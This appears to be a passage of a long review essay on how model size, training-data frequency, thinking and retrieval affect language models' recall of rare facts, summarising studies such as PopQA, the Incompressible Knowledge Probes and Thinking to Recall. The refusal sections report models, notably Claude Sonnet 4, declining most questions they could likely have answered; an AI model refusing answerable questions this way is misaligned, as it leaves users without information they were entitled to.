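The evidence suggests that a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, will usually answer a direct question correctly if the subject and the answer appear together in many documents. It does best when the answers come from a short, closed list, such as capital cities. It doesn't reliably know a given detail about a famous person, book or company, because some facts about famous subjects appear in few documents. Nikolić's results and the gains from extra training both suggest that small models also miss some popular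 facts that larger ones have learned.

It is still unclear how much of a small model's accuracy on frequent facts comes from guessing, and how close such a model comes to a much larger one on those facts.

Researchers could test whether small models know popular facts by using models whose training text is public, such as OLMo and Pythia. They would count how often each subject and answer occur together in that text, then compare small and large models on equally frequent facts, one relation at a time. To measure guessing, they could put invented names into the same questions. If a model says "football" for a third of invented athletes, it should get little credit for saying "football" about real ones. If small models know the most frequent facts about as well as large ones, the gap on those facts between a model of 1 billion parameters and one of 30 billion should almost vanish after this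 correction. A gap that stays wide would mean that size matters even for popular facts.

Whether the narrow claim is useful also depends on what people ask. If most real questions concern facts as common as the capital of Hungary, a small model could answer most of them from memory. PopQA and WiTQA can't show how common the facts in real questions are, because their makers chose the mixture of popular and rare facts. Finding out would take a large sample of questions people have put to chat assistants, sorted by how often each fact appears in the training text.

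## Does a larger model know more rare facts?

On the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, and GPT-3, nearly thirty times larger, scored 19%. This is a gain of less than 3 points for each tenfold increase in size. Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, concluded that no model of practical size would learn much about obscure subjects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. The two teams tested some of the same models, from the GPT-Neo family.

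### Counting the documents behind a fact

PopQA relies on page views, but Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in the text that models learn from. They used a program that recognises the names of people, places and things to record which documents mention which names, across five collections of text totalling 2.1 terabytes. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the count is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

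A document can mention both names without giving Dante's birthplace. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts are therefore too high, perhaps by a factor of three, but they can still separate common facts from rare ones. Counting pairs also matters, because when the two names occurred together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either name alone no longer predicted accuracy.

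BLOOM is a family of models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters and public training text. The largest correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents in that text, and more than 55% of those that had about ten thousand.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers looked at how people did on Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google. People given the relevant text did best on the rare facts, so these questions are probably not harder to understand. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents the collection contained, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The deletion removed about 30% of the collection.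 The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had few, both models did badly, so the deletion made little difference.

This is good evidence that seeing more documents about a fact causes a model to learn it. Both models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of size. To test that, Kandpal and colleagues compared BLOOM models of different sizes on the questions in Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant training documents. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.98).

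The researchers extended the line and calculated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters (a quintillion) to match people on these questions. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy. For comparison, the largest model Li used to fit the Incompressible Knowledge Probes has 1.6 trillion parameters. Matching people is also a demanding standard for a closed-book model, because the people could read the answer in the text.

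Kandpal and colleagues agreed with Mallen and colleagues that building larger models was a poor way to teach them rare facts, but the two groups disagreed about whether size helps at all. That question matters more now that some models have a trillion parameters.

### Gains in the seven tiers

The 1,400 questions in Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes, described earlier, come in seven tiers of difficulty. For each tier, the table shows how much accuracy rose with every tenfold increase in size across the 93 open-weight models. Li used six models to sort the questions, and the table also shows the smallest of these that answered each tier's questions correctly.

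| Tier | Smallest sorting model to answer correctly | Gain per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size not published | 8 points |
| 7 | None | 2 points |

The average of the seven gains is the overall figure of about 16 points. Size helped most in the middle tiers and very little at either end. Li explains this with an S-shaped curve for each tier:

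accuracy = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

Here N is the number of parameters and L is the highest accuracy models can reach in the tier. The midpoint m is the value of log N at which accuracy is half of L, and k sets how steeply the curve rises there. Harder tiers have midpoints at larger sizes. Across the sizes Li tested, nearly all models have learned the easiest facts, accuracy on tiers 3 to 5 is still rising with size, and almost none have begun to learn the hardest facts.

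If accuracy on facts of every degree of rarity follows curves like these, both older findings could be right. PopQA's nearly flat line would be the early part of a curve, before accuracy starts to rise quickly, and Kandpal and colleagues' straight line would be part of the rise.

The tiers are weak evidence for this, because Li sorted the questions by which models answered them correctly. Tier 1 contains questions that a model with 0.5 billion parameters got right, so nearly every larger model will too. Tier 7 contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong, so open-weight models are bound to do badly. The small gains from size at both ends come largely from this sorting, and so do the positions of the steps in between.

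The way the questions were sorted can't fully explain why accuracy rises with model size, because only five of the 93 models were used to sort them. If the other 88 had known rare facts more or less at random, their accuracy in the middle tiers would not have risen by 20 to 30 points for every tenfold increase in size. So larger models do know more of the facts that smaller models miss.

It is less clear that these facts are rare. Among the computer scientists in the questions, the median number of citations falls from 6,859 in tier 3 to 325 in tier 7, so rarity plays a part. But citations and a related measure, the h-index, explain only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised each researcher. The kind of fact also matters. Models' accuracy on founding years was about 20 points higher than prominence would predict for journals, and about 31 points lower for towns and other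 places. Li suggests this is because bibliographies all over the web mention journals alongside dates, while a town's founding date usually appears in one section of its Wikipedia page.

The hardest tiers separate the strongest models. On tier 6, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5% without thinking and 46.4% with it. On tier 7, the typical model scored about 8% and the best scored 22–28%, though Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses.

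### Size against coverage

*Predictable Confabulations* measures rarity independently of the models' answers. The researchers asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and collected about 8,900 references. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex database, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

A checking program looked up each reference and scored how well its title, authors, year, venue and identifier matched a real work. Another model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic, and the quality score is the match score multiplied by the relevance score. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checking program, so the others tested it against human ratings. It agreed with those ratings 94% of the time and never passed an invented reference as real.

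To separate the effects of size and coverage, the researchers fitted a formula to 16 of the models. They left out mixtures of experts, models that think before they answer and models of unknown size. The formula is

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For example, z = 0 gives 0.5, z = 2 gives 0.88 and z = −2 gives 0.12. The constant −5.19 sets where the curve starts to rise.

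The coefficients mean that z rises by 1.48 when a model has ten times as many parameters and by 0.46 when a topic has ten times as many works. A tenfold increase in model size therefore has about the same effect as 1,650 times as many works on the topic (1.48 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 3.2 tenfold increases). Ten times as many works has only about the same effect as doubling the model's size.

The figure of 1,650 is very rough. The standard errors of the two coefficients give a range of about 750 to 3,600. When the researchers instead scored only whether the model gave the exact title of a real paper, the coefficients became 2.08 and 0.52. Those values make a tenfold increase in size equivalent to 10,000 times as many works.

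Repetition still matters. A topic with ten times as many papers has many more facts to learn, so a given paper in it may come up only slightly more often. The researchers allow for this in their theory. The experiments on invented biographies are a better guide to the effect of repeating one fact. In them, a tenfold cut in repetition halved what models could store.

Model size alone explains about 42% of the variation in quality, and coverage explains about another 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. Two models of about the same size could differ in quality by as much as 0.23.

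The same study also reports how often the papers each model recalled correctly had been cited, which is more direct evidence about rare facts. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median fell by a little more than half for each tenfold increase in size. This result avoids the circularity in Li's tiers because the papers weren't sorted by which models knew them. It may understate what larger models know, because each model chose which papers to list and probably started with the ones it knew best.

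### Do the older results fit one family of curves?

The table uses the fitted formula to predict the quality score of models of three sizes on topics with three levels of coverage.

| Works on the topic | 4 billion parameters | 40 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

For a topic with 100 works, growing a model from 4 to 40 billion parameters raises the score by 0.10, and growing it from 40 to 400 billion raises it by 0.27. Tests of only the smaller models would show that size helps well-covered topics much more than obscure ones, which is roughly what PopQA found, but adding the largest model would show a strong effect on both.

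Gottesman and colleagues trained small models, with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. The larger ones did better on facts whose subject and answer occurred together in at least 100 pieces of that text, but size had little effect on rarer facts. Kandpal and colleagues also used a threshold of 100 documents, but found that accuracy on rarer facts rose clearly with size among models of up to 176 billion parameters.

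The PopQA results are harder to fit to the S-curve. A model that knew 15% of the answers would be well past the flat start of the curve, and a tenfold increase in size should add about 29 points. The observed gain was under 3 points, which the formula would predict for a model that knew a little under 1% of the answers. So the S-curve can explain the PopQA results only if nearly all of the 15% came from lucky guesses. That is possible, because many PopQA questions are easy to guess. But a formula for scholarly references may not apply to questions about film directors.

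The evidence for the S-shape is also modest. Across different ways of scoring relevance, the S-curve explained 50% to 61% of the variation in quality, and a straight line explained nearly as much, at 48% to 57%.

Newer models give the clearest evidence that size helps with rare facts at sizes people use. In Calderon and colleagues' results, multiplying the share of rare facts stored by the share of those recalled shows that Gemma 3 4B directly recalled 5.6% of all the rare facts, and Gemma 3 27B 21.3%. That is a gain of almost 16 points for less than a sevenfold increase in size, between models from the same developer. The test measured rarity by page views, as PopQA did, but the models are several years newer, and the facts, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles, may be easier to learn than some of PopQA's.

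If accuracy does follow an S-curve, then extending a straight line from its lower part underestimates what larger models can do, because the curve gets steeper before it levels off. Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of a quintillion parameters is therefore probably far too high. Even with an S-curve, though, a model must be very large to know rare facts well. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas. *Predictable Confabulations* estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The published coefficients, which are rounded, give about 33 trillion. Both figures are guesses, because the largest model used in the fit had only 405 billion parameters.

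### SimpleQA and current models

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, consists mostly of questions about rare facts. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of its 4,326 questions asked when towns in Colombia were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions to make SimpleQA Verified. They kept one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources, and questions whose sources restrict use by AI companies. They also balanced the topics and, in the final cut, removed questions that three leading models all answered correctly. One remaining question asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride basketball team in 2017–18.

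The table compares the closed-book accuracy of models from the same developer and generation. The SimpleQA scores come from Wei and colleagues and the SimpleQA Verified scores from Haas and colleagues.

| Models, from smallest to largest | Closed-book accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 5.1%, 5.7%, 23.5% | SimpleQA, November 2024 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 8.6%, 38.2% | SimpleQA, November 2024 |
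| OpenAI o1-mini, o1-preview | 8.1%, 42.7% | SimpleQA, November 2024 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Mini, GPT-5 | 10.2%, 17.3%, 50.9% | SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 10.2%, 27.8%, 55.3% | SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 |

The largest model in each family scored two to three times as high as the next-largest, or more. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the table can't show how much a tenfold increase in size raises the score.

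Refusals explain part of the gap between small and large models in some families. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the questions and GPT-5 Nano about 58%, so their scores may understate how many they could answer correctly. Refusals can't explain the difference between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, because both attempted about 99% of the questions. GPT-4o mini got 8.7% of those right and GPT-4o got 38%.

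Both teams favoured questions that strong models had got wrong. This should, if anything, narrow the gaps, because it removes some questions that only the stronger models would have answered. For the same reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 55% doesn't mean that it knows 55% of the rare facts people might ask about.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test that starts with questions closer to what many users want to know. It uses only facts supported by Wikipedia, so that models have probably seen them in training. But it then keeps the questions that models find hard, so it can't show how common rare facts are in people's questions either.

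More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test with 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. As of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 with thinking had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The test's main score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. At the test's release, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

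This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how much size contributed. The newer models may also have better training data and be better at declining questions they would get wrong. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on this test, at 1%. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part, so even a small model can score very well by declining almost everything.

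### More rare facts from the same number of parameters

Adding more training text of the same kind doesn't seem to be a good way to teach a small model rare facts and so reduce the need for a large one. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that five times as much text would usually bring only small gains. Adding different sources may not help much either, because the same facts tend to be common in all five collections they studied. The rank correlations between the collections' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that two collections put the questions in exactly the same order.

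Training directly on facts works better. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) took models that had already learned from ordinary text and trained them further on 46 million Wikidata triples. The model was given each triple's subject and relation and had to produce the object. The training program picked the triples with the highest errors more often, since some are harder to learn than others. In a trial with about 1% of the triples, this sampling method brought a small model to about 95% exact matches in 32,000 steps instead of 50,000.

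On the full set, Llama 2 13B reached an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, of 81.6, while T5-large, with 770 million parameters, reached 63.1. After further training on PopQA questions, the models trained on Wikidata did clearly better on other PopQA questions than the same models without the Wikidata training. PopQA's facts come from Wikidata, so these models had probably seen the answers, but the result shows that a model of fixed size can store and use many more rare facts if its training covers them.

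In this experiment, extra size helped T5 more than Llama 2. Llama 2 13B did only slightly better than Llama 2 7B overall, with no meaningful gain on rare or popular facts taken separately. T5-large clearly beat T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, especially on rare relations. Storage capacity is a likely reason. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 2 7B could hold about 300 bits for every triple, far more than most triples need, while T5-large could hold about 33 bits and T5-base only about 10. Extra parameters help when a model is close to its capacity, but they help much less when it has capacity to spare and needs more training.

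He et al. also found that all the models learned rare facts less well than popular ones. They measured the popularity of a subject or relation by how many triples it appears in, so a popular subject has many different facts rather than one repeated fact. The models may have learned facts about common relations more easily because they could partly guess the answers.

Ordinary training runs differ too. In Gottesman and colleagues' comparison, OLMo 2 1B scored 3.5 points higher on PopQA than its predecessor of the same size. Because so few of the questions concern frequent facts, about 3 of those points must have come from questions about less frequent ones. In 2022, Mallen and colleagues saw about the same gain from a tenfold increase in size. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it suggests that when unrelated models are compared, some of the apparent effect of size is due to training.

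Some methods from earlier sections also help without enlarging the model, such as marking useful text with a special token and training further with rewards. Apple's bank of extra parameters and Co-LMLM's store of phrases keep the running model small too, but they move the facts into separate storage, which also takes up space. They show that a small model can use rare facts stored elsewhere, but not how many it could hold itself.

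Li's comparison of newer and older models suggests that developers have so far used little of their models' spare capacity. One reason may be that teaching a model a fact that appears in only three documents takes too much repetition to be worthwhile.

### A test that could settle it

Much of the dispute comes from each team measuring rarity differently, and researchers could remove that difference with fairly little work. BLOOM's training text is public, and Kandpal and colleagues released their records of which documents in it mention which names. Researchers could use these to count the documents behind each PopQA question, then run the BLOOM models on the questions. If accuracy on questions with few documents rose steadily with model size, as it did on Natural Questions, PopQA's flat result would come from using page views or from testing too few large models. If accuracy stayed flat,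 the two question sets would differ in some other way, perhaps in how easy they are to guess.

A fuller test would train models from about 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters on the same text. It would group facts by the number of documents that state them, and use invented names to measure guessing. If the S-curve account is right, each group would trace a similar curve, and every tenfold drop in the number of documents would shift the curve towards larger models by about the same amount. That shift would show how much larger a model must be to learn facts that are ten times rarer. If the curves for the rarest facts stayed flat even in the largest models, Mallen and colleagues would be right that size doesn't help with those facts.

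Such a test should also give each model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it can supply the missing fact. Otherwise, higher accuracy in larger models could mean either that they store more rare facts or that they are better at recalling them.

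## Are the facts a large model gets wrong missing or out of reach?

Letting a large model think before it answers can bring out facts that it has stored but otherwise fails to produce. On facts from Wikipedia, thinking recovers so many that the strongest models have probably stored most of what they get wrong. On rarer facts, the results are mixed, and nobody has yet checked whether the models stored them.

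### What thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues tested models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on WikiProfile. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but failed to recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking could improve guesses about both kinds of fact, so the difference suggests that it mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

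Thinking raised recall by the most percentage points where recall had been weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the recall of stored facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which cut the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. But popular facts had less room to improve, and thinking fixed roughly 70% of the model's failures on them, compared with just over half of its failures on rare facts, so rare facts remained harder to recall. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them.

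The contrast between stored and unstored facts is probably somewhat exaggerated. A model gets many stored facts wrong only on the reversed questions, but it tends to get an unstored fact wrong on all four plain questions. Thinking therefore has fewer wrong answers to correct when the fact is stored, so some of the difference would appear even if thinking helped equally on every question.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the gains:

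- **More varied guesses.** Thinking might make a model's answers differ more from one attempt to the next, so that one of them is more likely to be right. The researchers found the opposite. Models trained to think gave a higher share of correct answers to the same question when thinking was on, so they had become more consistent.
- **Inference.** A model might work the answer out from other facts. The researchers think this unlikely because each question asks for a single link, such as where Oasis played their first show. They concede that a model which lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, so inference too would work better on stored facts.
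- **Easier recall.** Thinking might help the model find the stored fact itself. The researchers favour this explanation as the simplest.

Inference is hard to tell from recall on reversed questions. A model asked to name Bobby Paterson's band could list Scottish bands and recall the bassist of each. This is a kind of inference, but it works only if the model has stored the link from the band to Paterson.

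### Up to 100 attempts at each question

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked more closely at how thinking helps. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without thinking. Switching modes leaves the parameters unchanged, so any gain must come from how the model uses them. They asked the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, the latter limited to four relations with many possible answers.

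The researchers measured the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 100. A model that gives the right answer in 1% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting it at least once in 100. Models without thinking did not catch up with models that used it as k grew, and the gap often widened. They would have caught up if thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely. Thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified at some values of k.

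To summarise each comparison, the researchers averaged the relative gain over all values of k, giving larger k more weight:

Ω = Σ k × (score with thinking − score without) ÷ (score without) ÷ Σ k

Weaker models had a higher Ω, and all three models had a higher Ω on SimpleQA Verified, the harder set. Gekhman and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models have more stored facts they can't reach. Part of the pattern arises because Ω measures relative gain, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% gain and a rise from 50% to 55% as only 10%.

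The gains from thinking don't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step, and thinking helped no more on the other 10%, though the margin of error is wide because there are so few of these complex questions.

### Filler text and related facts

The researchers proposed two ways thinking works and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so more tokens before the answer mean more processing, whatever those tokens contain. To test this, they replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

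The model might do better in thinking mode simply because its developers trained it more in that mode. To check this, the researchers compared repeating the filler sentence with including it only once, and repeating it consistently worked better. On SimpleQA Verified, the gains grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

With real thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, so filler roughly supplied about three quarters of the single-attempt gain on one and nearly nine tenths on the other. Over many attempts, filler fell short of real thinking. The gains from filler are good evidence for the recall view, because filler contains no facts from which to work out an answer. But not every success with filler shows knowledge. In one example, the model was asked what year the inventor Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered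 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with filler, which could be a lucky change of guess.

The second way is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer, an effect called factual priming. The researchers used another model to list the facts mentioned in the thinking, and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. When Gemini answered the question again, it did much better with this list than with meaningless text of the same length, even when thinking was off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the list worked as well as full thinking.

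When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model answered wrongly without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. When the researchers turned thinking off and gave it the first nine names, it again answered Birendra. With filler of the same length in place of the names, it gave the seventh king. The list of kings probably resembles the text the model learned the fact from, so thinking helps here in much the same way as the passage in Calderon and colleagues' storage test.

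A model can also mislead itself in this way. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the samples whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one error. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions may cause both factual errors in the thinking and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question. The gap shrank but remained. Keeping only samples with correct facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Doing this in practice would require a fact-checker, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly.

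Models also don't make the best use of thinking by default when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four thinking models recalled facts better on TriviaQA and Natural Questions when the prompt also told them to think step by step, which is unnecessary for mathematics or coding. Training with rewards for correct answers improved recall further, so current results with thinking probably understate how much models could recall.

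### Thirty pairs on the Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li compared 30 pairs of model runs, one with thinking and one without, on the seven tiers of the Incompressible Knowledge Probes. Thinking improved the score in 18 pairs and added only 2.3 points on average. Li reports that the benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, the hardest, which suggests that thinking helps models retrieve facts but can't supply ones they never stored. If large models had stored nearly all the facts in tier 7, thinking should have helped them recall a good share, as it did on WikiProfile. This is the best evidence here for the view that model size is the limit.

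The average conceals very different results. The table shows accuracy without and then with thinking for five of the models.

| Model | All tiers | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.1% → 77.3% | 77% → 96% | 34% → 84% | 16% → 46% | 6% → 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.1% → 70.7% | 66% → 93% | 25% → 71% | 7% → 25% | 6% → 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.1% → 70.2% | 80% → 84% | 39% → 66% | 19% → 33% | 8% → 15% |
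| GPT-5 | 75.8% → 76.5% | 92% → 93% | 80% → 83% | 44% → 46% | 17% → 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.6% → 61.6% | 87% → 77% | 77% → 48% | 37% → 12% | 11% → 6% |

The first three models gained most in tier 5, which contains questions that a 235-billion-parameter model got wrong. They gained even in tier 7. DeepSeek's gain may be unusual, because without thinking it scores like a model about a tenth of its size. But Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 8 points, close to its gain of about 7 on SimpleQA Verified in Gekhman and colleagues' tests.

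GPT-5 hardly changed, although on WikiProfile thinking cut its recall failures from 34% of the facts to 12%. This may be because GPT-5 thinks by default. Calderon and colleagues set its thinking to zero for their comparison, but if Li kept the default settings, some of the 30 pairs compare two runs that both used thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse, which Li attributes mostly to more refusals. The average of 2.3 points therefore probably understates how much thinking alone helps a model recall facts.

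In *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, the outside researchers Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found errors in the study's first version and considered the effect of thinking small. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated size was 2.2 times larger with thinking than without. After Sturb and LawrenceC corrected the scoring and removed faulty questions, the ratio fell to 1.2, but for xAI's Grok-4.20 it was still 3.9.

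### How far "nearly everything" reaches

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of WikiProfile's facts, but this finding applies only to Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in their training text. Calderon and colleagues also describe the facts as relatively prominent.

A model may also pass the storage test without having stored the fact. The passage before the missing name or date has a median length of 100 words, and a well-informed model might work out the answer from clues in it. For example, a passage that names a politician's party, region and decade leaves few candidates for the person who came next in office. The researchers took precautions against this, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed the test for only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the passages don't give the answers away. But a larger model can combine the clues with far more knowledge, so Gemma's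 score doesn't show how often GPT-5 inferred an answer it hadn't stored.

GPT-5 scored only 44% on tier 6 of the Incompressible Knowledge Probes. This doesn't contradict the WikiProfile result, because Li asked plain questions and didn't test whether the model had stored the facts. For many facts, nobody can yet say whether GPT-5 failed to store them or failed to recall them.

### Refusals that look like missing knowledge

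A model that replies "I don't know" may still have stored the answer. Such replies hardly affect the WikiProfile results, where refusals and partly right answers together made up less than 5% of replies, but they can lower a model's score on Li's questions.

The scores behind Li's falling size estimates for Claude Opus show how much this can matter. Version 4.6 scored 73.5% without thinking, 4.7 scored 67.6% and 4.8 scored 61.9%. They did about equally well on the easiest tiers, but on tier 5, where the later versions had more questions to refuse, the scores fell from 77% to 59% to 41%.

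The evidence is clearer for two versions of Claude Sonnet. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and scored 77%, while its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85% and scored 15%. Sonnet 4 was right almost every time it answered. A model that answers only when it is nearly certain has probably also declined many questions it could have answered correctly. Li points out that this is plausible but unproven, since nobody can see the answers Sonnet 4 withheld.

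Refusals also make it harder to tell how much thinking improves recall. Claude Opus 4.1's score on tier 5 rose from 25% to 71% with thinking. Li describes it as a model that knows but refuses, so thinking may have made it more willing to answer as well as better at recalling facts. Either way, most of those facts were already in its parameters. Li suggests trying to recover refused answers with different prompts or by changing the model's internal state as it runs.

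### Answers a model can rank but not produce

Another way to find stored facts is to look inside the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They asked roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model. If the correct answer wasn't among them, they added it.

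The researchers paired correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and measured a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. Some scores came from the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability it gave to an answer or to the statement that the answer was true. For an internal score, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct. They trained it on separate questions so that it couldn't learn the test answers.

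One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo about 1%. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by probability put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs, and the classifier did so in all eight. Gemma 2 never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

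The internal score measured more knowledge than every visible score for all three models and all four relations. The average gain was 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. For 56% of the questions, none of a model's 1,000 answers was correct. In some of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions, the classifier still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one when it was added.

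These results support both views. Models hold some facts that they almost never produce, even when asked repeatedly. But the classifier recognised the correct answer for only about a sixth of the questions that a model had failed 1,000 times. Models of this size therefore probably lack most of the facts needed to answer such questions, although a better classifier might find more. The classifier can also rank the correct answer first by chance when there are only a few wrong answers to compare it with. The study did not test larger models because of the cost, so it can't show how many of GPT-5's wrong answers involve facts that the model holds but doesn't produce.

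### A storage test for facts beyond Wikipedia

Researchers could settle much of this with a storage test on the questions in Li's hardest tiers. For each question a large model gets wrong, they would find documents outside Wikipedia that state the answer, such as a town's website for its founding year or a conference programme for a computer scientist's work. They would cut each text off just before the answer and have the model continue it. Founding years would work well, because a passage can suggest a period without revealing the exact year.

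The researchers would repeat the test with similar documents about institutions founded after the model's training ended, to measure how often the passage gives the answer away. Any correct answers about these institutions must come from clues in the passage or luck. The researchers would also instruct the model to always answer, and ask each plain question with thinking fully off and fully on.

If GPT-5 could complete the passages for most of the tier 6 questions it gets wrong, but did far worse on the newer institutions, recall would be the main obstacle even for facts well beyond Wikipedia, and better thinking would help more than extra parameters. If it could complete only a few, and larger models could complete more, the facts would be missing from the model and model size would be the limit. Calderon and colleagues estimate that testing one leading model on WikiProfile costs about $500,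 so a test like this would cost very little compared with training a larger model.

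## When does looking a fact up beat remembering it?

A model can answer with a fact it hasn't stored if its search finds the right page and it reads that page correctly. In tests published between 2022 and 2024, a single search failed so often that large models sometimes did better from memory on well-known subjects. Newer systems can search several times before they answer, which usually beats memory and has made small models much better at rare facts.

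### How a lookup works and where it fails

In retrieval, a search program first ranks passages from a collection, such as Wikipedia or the web, by how well they fit the question. BM25 does this by comparing words. Contriever and similar programs turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and look for the closest match. The system then chooses how many of the top passages to give the model, which reads them and answers.

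Each step of looking up a fact can fail. A search about a famous person may return a passage about a building named after them. If the system gives the model only the top result, an answer in the second is lost. The model can also misread a good passage. Maekawa and colleagues gave Flan-T5-small a passage describing Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary White, and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. Asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, the model answered Mary White. They found that small models tend to pick a name close to the question's words in the passage.

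Models that write their own search queries can miss the relevant text by searching too narrowly. *Jan-nano Technical Report* (Dao and Vu, 2025) describes two questions on which a model with 8 billion parameters limited its search to certain years, missed the relevant results and made up an answer. A model half its size searched without the limit and got both questions right.

### One paragraph from Wikipedia

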